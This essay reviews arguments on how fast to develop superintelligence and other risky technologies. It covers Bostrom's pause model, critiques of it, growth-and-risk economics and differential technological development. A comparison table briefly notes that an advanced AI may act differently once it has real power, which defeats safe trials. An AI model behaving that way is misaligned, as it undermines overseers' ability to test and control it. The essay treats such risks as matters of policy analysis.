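Bostrom bases his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" on these results. The advice to pause late is more convincing than the advice to hurry. At current death rates, launching five years earlier would spare about 310 million people, but the added risk of nearly six percentage points amounts to an expected 470 million deaths. Hurrying still comes out ahead in the model, partly because of its inflated death rate and partly because it discounts later years and assumes that life after the launch will be twice as good. The burst of rapid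 safety progress is also an assumption, although a reasonable one.

The best length for a pause depends on what else happens at the time. If anti-ageing treatments cut the annual death rate to one in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the 50 percent scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the world became more dangerous, the best pause would be shorter. Bostrom thinks this is more likely, because AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke wars, while new medicines take years to pass clinical trials.

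With safety tests, the length of the pause depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. In this version, the new system's risk is unknown. It could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, and researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time, so a single pass proves little, but repeated failures are a clear warning. If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5. In another scenario they shorten the pause by two years but slightly raise the risk. In both cases tests leave people better off on average, provided that those in charge stop when a system fails.

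Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, the public might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could drive the work into military laboratories. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance suddenly when the pause ended. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its head start to work on safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, much shorter than the pause needed in his own scenario.

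### Consent and future generations

The mathematical statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but found Bostrom's paper shocking. His main complaint is that it doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step, though he would not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He doubts that a majority would agree. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

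Haggstrom is right that an increase in average life expectancy doesn't entitle anyone to gamble with other people's lives. Surgeons need their patient's permission even when the operation is clearly worthwhile. A vote wouldn't remove the conflict between young and old, though, because a healthy majority could vote to wait while the sick died. Haggstrom also mentions that an immediate launch is sometimes the best choice in Bostrom's calculations at a 95 percent risk, but this is true only if safety research achieves nothing and people don't discount the future. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice in the same model is never to launch.

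A reader who commented on the paper online raised a problem with a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain, with 1,400 more years for the survivors, would be exactly as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would call the massacre monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the massacre would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the massacre would produce extreme inequality between the dead and the living. Those differences are real, but they don't answer the point about future generations.

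Several readers thought that Bostrom had misjudged what existing people want. Many people alive today care whether humanity continues. Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as one plausible part of a more complicated morality and wanted to work out what it implies by itself. He correctly added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, but this doesn't show that voters are indifferent to extinction.

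Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait considerably longer. One reader recalculated the best date on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k = 0.1, the wait increases from 9.5 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 7. Life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so a fairly small loss to people alive today greatly reduces the risk that no one comes after them.

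### The assumed 1,400 years

Other readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom partly agreed. Raising it would barely change the timing. Even if people could live for a billion years, the risk at which to launch for k = 0.1 would rise only from 19.4 to 20 percent. A much lower figure would lengthen the wait. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 40, they should wait until the risk had fallen to about 7 percent, which would take around 20 years from a 50 percent start. The case for a short wait therefore depends on superintelligence making great progress against ageing, though not on anything close to immortality.

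The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment and that death is the worst outcome. Some readers feared that a small group of powerful people would control the superintelligence and deny its benefits to everyone else, or even keep them in servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the risk worth accepting, but nobody can confidently estimate by how much.

The most useful objection of this kind is that people might stay alive in other ways. Better medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and some readers hoped that the brains of the dead could be preserved for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer, but he noted that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. His paper includes calculations of what would happen if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but he doesn't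 estimate how likely that is, even though the likelihood affects how long it makes sense to wait.

### A thought experiment or a recommendation

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the explicit restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and says it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown it when challenged. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers or heads of AI companies who might take it literally. Another critic predicted that people would repeat the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions behind it.

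Bostrom defends his approach by saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a single moral view, as he did with the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a good defence of the calculations but a weaker one of his closing slogan, which he offers as a practical conclusion even though he has left the analysis from the impersonal view to future work. Someone who gives that view real weight should expect it to lengthen the wait, often by decades.

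### Why space settlement can wait

The same reasoning gives space settlement very little urgency, though Bostrom's paper does not discuss the subject. Settlers on Mars would still age. A settlement could save people alive today only if they had moved there before a catastrophe that killed everyone else. Suppose that 50,000 people lived in a fully self-sufficient settlement, and that there was a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe during their lifetimes. The settlement would save an expected 5,000 lives, which is about as many as ordinary causes kill on Earth in 42 minutes.

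The settlers' descendants might rebuild civilisation, but that counts only on the impersonal view. A delay in settling Mars would disappoint people who hope to live there themselves, though they could still go later if superintelligence extended their lives as Bostrom expects.

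## The case that faster progress lowers total risk

In Bostrom's calculations, speed mostly trades off against safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run if all technologies speed up together. Their argument uses growth economics and starts from the fact that the world is already dangerous.

### Risk as time spent in danger

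Suppose that the yearly risk of a human-made catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk is then the hazard rate at each level of technology, multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level and added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. X is the integral of δ(A)/(dA/dt) over A, which weights the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of levels makes X smaller.

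Suppose humanity takes 50 years to cross a stage with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, then 40 years to cross one with 0.5 percent, and faces no risk after that. X is 50 × 0.001 + 40 × 0.005, or 0.25, which means a 22 percent chance of catastrophe. If humanity moved twice as fast, X would be 0.125 and the chance would fall to 12 percent. People living through the faster version would reach the dangerous stage 25 years sooner and might well conclude that the speed had made their world riskier, which would be true for a while.

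Stopping for good in the first stage would look safer for a long time, because a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year takes 250 years to add up to 0.25. But the risk would keep accumulating, and the chance of catastrophe would reach 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Permanent stagnation at any level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was probably lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and enough repeats would presumably lead to catastrophe.

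A temporary pause does much less damage, and how much depends on when it happens. In the invented example, a ten-year pause during the first stage raises the chance of catastrophe from 22 percent to 23 percent. The same pause during the second stage raises it to 26 percent, and a pause after the danger has passed doesn't change it.

The theorem is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If the hazard rate stays at 0.5 percent a year forever, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, but faster progress can still bring it sooner. Civilisation would last 1,000 years on average at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, but only 200 years at 0.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can reduce civilisation's life expectancy in this way. Someone who expects the danger never to pass therefore has a reason to stop progress early, and the argument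 for speed works only if there is some reason to expect the danger to pass.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress can lower total risk by making people richer. A society can reduce risk by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a dangerous production process or paying for pandemic detection. Richer people miss that consumption less and have more to lose in a catastrophe. In the economists' model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. A poor society accepts the danger because it badly needs the extra consumption, while a rich one makes large sacrifices for safety, so the yearly risk rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once its people can afford to clean up.

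This works only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. Economists measure how quickly with a number called γ, which also describes how strongly people dislike gambling with their income. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, but when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being approaches a ceiling. In the model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the yearly risk still falls, but so slowly that the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

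The paper's illustration starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It assumes that today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and that technology grows by 2 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the risk peaks around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years' worth of progress, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate declines slowly. By the paper's formula, it eventually falls by only 0.4 percent of its value each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

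Some of these numbers were chosen to make the graph clear, so the 65 percent is not a forecast. But the size of the gain is still useful for comparison with the risks of the ten-year jump. If the jump also brought a one-off risk of just over 1 percent, perhaps because developers had less time to make AI safe, it would do more harm than good.

Faster growth also lowers risk in the model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. The paper therefore doesn't support people who want both rapid growth and unregulated AI, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in a remark about the investor Marc Andreessen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from such models. If societies sensibly put more weight on safety as they grow richer, perhaps safety already deserves more attention than growth. The two lessons are compatible, because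 a society can welcome growth in general and still spend much more on protection.

A harder problem is that the model has a single planner who chooses the best policy. Real governments compete, and a country may spend its extra wealth on weapons because it fears a rival. Growth would then fund weapons as well as safety measures.

### Whether the danger is temporary

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the present danger to be temporary. Many people who care about the distant future believe in a "time of perils", a short period of high risk that humanity must get through before becoming much safer. Preventing a catastrophe now is worth millions of future years only if later centuries are far safer. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year forever, humanity could expect another 1,000 years, and removing all risk for the next century would add only 100.

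The *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* reports that he considers the wealth argument the best case for a time of perils. But he objected to an earlier version of it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) started with a model in which consumption itself raised the risk and spending on safety lowered it. Thorstad answered that the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. People could stop increasing their consumption and still learn how to make deadlier viruses, so shifting spending from consumption to safety might not lower the risk.

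Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism because technology now raises the risk directly. That answers the specific criticism, but the hopeful result also depends on the assumption that a society could always reduce the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and spending every gain from new technology on safety. If danger instead grew faster than the means of controlling it, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that in this case neither faster nor slower growth would change the chance of survival. This fairly defends the claim that speed does not reduce humanity's chances, but it provides no evidence that the danger will pass.

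Nobody knows which case is real. Detecting new diseases may become cheap enough to keep up with people who can engineer them, or a few people with cheap equipment may always be able to do more harm than a rich society can prevent. *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the earlier model, called its conclusions "not very robust" because one simple equation stood in for all the ways the world might affect risk. The newer model also relies on a single equation, though a better one.

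### When the danger lies in the next step

The argument changes if the danger is a transition risk instead of a state risk. The economist Charles Jones has compared risky innovation to Russian roulette. If every new technology carries the same chance of disaster whenever it arrives, speed doesn't change the total risk, and developing ten technologies in one year is as dangerous as developing them over a century. Stopping forever would be the safest choice, because humanity would never take the remaining steps.

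Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, ζ, to describe how strongly the yearly transition risk depends on the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies that yearly risk by 2^ζ and halves the time spent taking the steps. If ζ is 1, these effects cancel and the total transition risk stays the same, as in Russian roulette. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29 percent, and if ζ is 2, it doubles the total. A value above 1 seems plausible when people need time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

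Good policy can make faster progress safer even then. In the model, once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly those sacrifices reduce risk. With the values from the earlier illustration, the limit is 5 instead of 1. But in that illustration, society makes no sacrifices until about 2049, and until then the limit stays at 1. The authors also warn that their formula assumes a single safety measure can cover every experiment under way. Testing sewage for new viruses can do this, but protective equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

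In the revised version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed of progress that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", but can be finite. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business publication's commentary on the paper, faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, an intermediate speed may be safest.

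The next table gives an invented example in which humanity has to cross a dangerous range of technology. The state risk is 0.2 percent per year of the crossing. Haste adds a transition risk of 8 percent if the crossing takes ten years, 4 percent if it takes twenty, and so on. The middle columns give cumulative risk, X from before.

| Years taken | From state risk | From transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
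|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 19% |

2PM concluded that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". In this example, speeding up would lower total risk for a society that would otherwise take a century, but raise it for one that would take five years. The best speed also depends on how dangerous the world is during the crossing. If the state risk were four times as high, the safest crossing would take ten years instead of twenty.

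AI probably involves both kinds of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the use of existing models as a state risk and the training of stronger ones, whose properties nobody yet knows, as a transition risk. Slower development adds to the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged, while a pause stops only the transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same division. In both papers, slower development can still be safer if researchers use the extra time to learn how to protect later models. Whether it is safer in practice depends on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

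### Speeding up AI alone

The theorem covers a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the risk arrives sooner by the same amount. Vaccines, treaties and safety research would all have to speed up as much as the most dangerous inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which acceleration is unbalanced. The hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x = 1/(1 + t)² represents protective tools and policies that improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of A.

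Suppose technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster progress. For k below 1, total risk is 1/(1 − k). With no progress, k is 0, total risk is 1, and the chance of survival is 37 percent. With k at 0.5, total risk is 2 and the chance of survival drops to 14 percent. Once k reaches 1, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Stagnation is now the safest path, although it led to certain catastrophe in the simple model.

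AI development resembles this counterexample to the extent that faster AI progress doesn't speed up protective work. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and researchers running clinical trials have to wait to see what happens to patients. But AI could speed up some protective work, such as designing vaccines or finding security flaws in software. If it sped up everything that matters for safety by the same amount, the theorem would apply. Nobody has shown that AI does this, and a company that makes its own models more capable has no obvious way to make governments learn faster.

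The same problem weakens the theorem as an argument against pausing AI. Institutions and medicine could keep improving during a pause, so it would be very different from the general stagnation that makes catastrophe certain. But other dangerous technologies could also advance, and the world would lack whatever protection AI might have provided. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all technology, which is the idea behind differential technological development.

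### If progress brings the end closer

Ord's work on humanity's trajectory distinguishes an end to humanity whose timing is fixed by outside events from one that progress brings closer. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he uses this distinction against the even simpler argument that progress has tended to make life better and so should come sooner.

In a simple model, the quality of life is 1 this year and rises by one point each year. If an outside event such as an asteroid ends humanity after five years, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Moving all progress forward by a year raises the total to 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. But if humanity destroys itself as soon as it has passed level 5, the faster path gives only 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

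Some endings, such as the Sun burning out or a supervolcanic eruption, have a fixed date. Ord's examples of endings that depend on progress include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow decline as bureaucracy or decadence builds up. We can't tell which kind of ending lies ahead from historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives. Ord thinks economists have overlooked the problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward. Discounting the future also hides the problem, but defending progress on that basis amounts to saying that people now may gain at the expense of those who come last.

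Ord doesn't conclude that faster progress is bad. He says his argument leaves open whether progress is better than no progress, and he would welcome a case that faster progress lengthens humanity's future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one. The ending Ord describes, whose timing depends on progress, is an extreme transition risk, a fatal step that humanity will take sooner or later. Under state risk, by contrast, skipping a year also avoids that year's danger, as Ord has noted.

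The two effects differ greatly in size. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a ten-year jump raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. If survival meant a million more years, the jump would add an expected 7,000 years, while by Ord's reasoning humanity would lose ten. But a rushed step that lowered the chance of survival by 0.7 points would lose the same number of expected years. Ord's lost years hardly matter if speed has any noticeable effect on survival, in either direction. His more important point is that nobody can tell whether faster progress is good without knowing what is likely to end humanity.

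### How much risk growth is worth

Where faster AI does raise the risk, people have to decide how much risk its benefits would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. He calls these risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what determines how much risk is justified.

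In his simple model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. For the average American, a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
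|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI at all. Since nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one, the model can't settle whether to go ahead. But it does show that if the benefit of extra consumption falls off quickly, people should accept very little risk for it. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to present well-being, so by Jones's formula it would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 percent. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a planner with γ above 1 also tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

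Longer lives change how much risk is acceptable, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. In a slide presentation, Jones (2025) reports that people with a γ of 3 would accept a 25 percent risk from an AI that halved death rates, compared with 2 percent or less for faster growth alone. Bostrom's surgery analogy relies on the same reasoning. The risk of launching superintelligence early is therefore much easier to defend for its medical benefits than for its economic ones.

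Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly criticize this kind of model for treating stopping as perfectly safe. If AI would reduce other dangers that people would face without it, then refusing it also carries a risk, and a higher risk from AI may be worth accepting. Dangers that AI would leave unchanged are not a reason to accept that higher risk.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses the separate question of how much to pay for making AI safer, without counting future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. In the paper's baseline calculation, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own assumptions, under which spending a whole year's GDP would remove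 only a quarter of a 1 percent risk. That reduction would be worth about $25,000 a person but cost $85,000. Very large spending makes sense only if cheaper ways to reduce the risk exist.

The world has done little to reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that work specifically on existential risk received about $100 million in 2020, or little more than one cent per person. They think this greatly understates the effort, since it leaves out regulation and work against smaller disasters. But they also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far less than they should even by conventional standards. If governments already neglect protection that today's citizens would gladly pay for, a lack of wealth isn't what stops them, and getting richer sooner may not help.

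## The case for slowing some technologies and not others

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make conquest impractical.

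### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

The term "differential technological development" dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which argued that nobody can completely enforce a ban on a profitable technology, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it is useless against a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after one release. Governments can still influence how fast each technology arrives, and in what order. Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He also wanted to promote surveillance, information technology, the enhancement of human intelligence and superintelligence, because each could help against many dangers at once.

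Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the principle more generally. In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, he observed that funding can change the circumstances in which a technology is developed, and that those circumstances shape its effects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extended the idea beyond technology, favouring progress in philosophy and social institutions ahead of powerful tools. Ord, writing for Forethought, argued that if speeding up everything would do harm but speeding up some parts would do good, then speeding up only the remaining parts would probably do more harm than speeding up everything.

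In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. They recommend delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, explains these terms in his own chapter. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing its source. A substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), kept the approach but dropped the old name.

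Solar power is their best evidence that this can work. Governments and companies supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89 percent.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more political version in late 2023. His essay won praise both from people who wanted faster AI and from people who feared it, according to 80,000 Hours. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the aim as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". He would speed up open-source vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools that let people share data without giving up privacy. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away without anyone having to order a lockdown. Buildings filter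 their air, pocket testers detect the virus, and about 60 percent of people follow a tester's prompt to wear a mask or stay at home.

Buterin distrusts central control because the authorities may themselves be the danger, so he would reject much of the surveillance that Bostrom favoured. He also opposes slowing technology in general, because growth has done people a great deal of good and whoever cheats on a general slowdown gets ahead. But he took seriously the criticism that superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. His first answer is legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to cause a disaster. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. In March 2026 he preferred this to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a halt to AI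 data centres, according to Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*.

### Telling protection from danger

The approach requires someone to decide which technologies are protective, and thoughtful people disagree about this. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which looks purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Some people tell Nielsen that connecting brains to computers is obviously defensive because it would help humans keep up with AI, while others find it obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use it to control people.

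Experts can also miss a danger. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

Nielsen's criticism is strongest against broad labels such as "AI" or "biotechnology", and much weaker against a specific project with one direct effect. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, for instance, protects secrets from a threat that engineers can already describe, and it has few obvious other uses. Sandberg accepts that the method works worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is about as general as a technology can be, so a policy of speeding up or slowing down "AI" means little unless it specifies which systems it covers.

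### Estimates of the danger

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He gave no deadline and no breakdown by technology. In another article, he reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction over five centuries above 30 percent, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving. These figures measure different things, since Leslie's comes to about 7 percent a century if the risk is steady, and Rees's covers the collapse of civilisation, which could happen without everyone dying.

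Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. Its estimate of the total risk was 1 in 6. It gave no estimate for space settlement. Ord warned that any of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. They also predate ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

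AI researchers have answered a similar question in much larger numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would have consequences as bad as human extinction. Building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes, and these respondents' answers to another question depended heavily on its wording. The survey shows that serious worry is common in the field, but it can't be used to rank AI against other technologies because it asked only about AI.

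### Which technology should come first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also gave an argument for reaching superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually. If superintelligence went well, it could advise governments and help design defences against later inventions. His main example was nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which might produce destructive self-copying devices before anyone had a defence. Superintelligence would shorten the time without a defence, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one possible exception, because nanotechnology would make it easier to copy human minds into computers, which some people might consider a safer route to superintelligence.

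The argument is easier to check with symbols. Let a be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and b the chance that another technology does if people face it without help. Let r be the fraction of b that remains when a well-behaved superintelligence is there to help. The chances of surviving both are

AI first: (1 − a) × (1 − rb)

AI second: (1 − b) × (1 − a).

Developing AI first is better whenever r is below 1. This holds however dangerous AI is, because people face the same risk from AI, a, in either order.

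Ord estimates the risk from AI at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pathogens at about 3.3 percent. Suppose each is a risk faced only once. If superintelligence completely removed the danger from pathogens, the chance of surviving both would be 90 percent with AI first and 87 percent with AI second. But if rushing to develop AI first raised its risk from 10 percent to more than 13, the advantage would disappear. Ord's margin of error for AI alone runs from about 3 to 30 percent, so we can't tell from these estimates which order is safer.

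Nielsen argues that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, r would be above 1 and it would be better for AI to come second. Sandberg adds that even a safe superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks.

In practice, nobody can ensure that AI arrives entirely before or after engineered pathogens. Biologists can already modify viruses, and Sandberg expects AI-assisted genomics and automated laboratories to let more people do dangerous work. AI could therefore help attackers years before any superintelligence helped defenders. The sensible priority is protection that would help whichever comes first, such as vaccines against whole families of viruses and better screening of orders by companies that sell made-to-order DNA. Sandberg wants this screening to go beyond lists of known pathogens so that it can also detect new ones.

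For space settlement, b is close to zero for the foreseeable future, because a base on the Moon threatens hardly anyone on Earth. Bostrom's argument therefore gives no reason to delay settlement, since putting AI first would remove almost no risk. It also gives no reason to hurry settlement, since a base on Mars would teach researchers little about making AI safe. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and had settlements elsewhere by the time they could destroy themselves. To repeat that order with AI, people would have to settle space very quickly. Musk himself thinks a Mars city would take twenty years or more, and half of the AI risk that Ord estimates for the century could easily fall within the time needed to make the city self-sufficient.

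Bostrom does see one distant danger in space, an uncoordinated race to colonise it in which self-replicating probes might use up cosmic resources just to make more copies of themselves. This danger is a reason to agree on rules before anyone launches such probes, but it hardly applies to a Moon base supplied from Earth.

### Features that justify a slower pace

The table compares the worst plausible failures of five technologies. The entries are rough judgements, and nuclear technology covers both weapons and power stations.

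| Technology | How fast harm spreads | Can people reverse a failure? | Are safe trials possible? | Who can proceed alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Minutes to days, through networks and copied software | Perhaps not, if they lose control | Partly; a system may act differently once it has real power | A few companies and states now, probably many more later |
| Synthetic biology | Days to months, through infection | Rarely, once a new pathogen is widespread | Partly; sealed laboratories can leak | Many laboratories |
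| Nuclear technology | Minutes to hours in a war, days after a reactor accident | Not after a war; partly after an accident | Yes for reactors, no for a war | A limited number of states |
| Geoengineering with airborne particles | Months to years | Partly; particles fall out, but a sudden stop could cause rapid warming | Only on a small scale | Many states, perhaps some private groups |
| Space settlement | Mostly confined to the settlement | Usually, for people on Earth | Yes, with uncrewed flights and small outposts | A few states and companies |

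Slowing a technology is most valuable when a failure would spread before anyone could respond, could not be undone, and would not show up in a small trial. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause, but that method would not work for a technology whose first failure could kill everyone. A fast-spreading failure is less worrying if people can repair it, as with a faulty software update that stops computers worldwide for a day. An irreversible failure doesn't justify slowing a whole technology if it stays local and engineers can test for it. Astronauts' deaths are irreversible, for example, but NASA can require an uncrewed landing first without delaying the rest of spaceflight.

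By these standards, the case for slower development is strongest for advanced AI and the riskiest parts of synthetic biology, and there is almost no case for slowing early space settlement. Geoengineering falls in between. Nielsen cites the climate scientist Alan Robock's concern that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon, and a small trial might never reveal this. A programme could expand in steps and pause after each one to measure rainfall. But waiting also has a downside, because some people see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

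The number of actors matters because one mistake may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that releasing a modified organism would be disastrous, and that each group able to release it has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one group releases it is 23 percent with five groups and 64 percent with twenty. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague call this the unilateralist's curse.

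Sandberg reviewed past attempts to restrict technologies and found that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when a single authority can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition, since they need rare materials and plants that are easy to spot. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s largely because anyone could copy the code. No ban in his review worked completely, but imperfect bans can still be worth having, and Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly.

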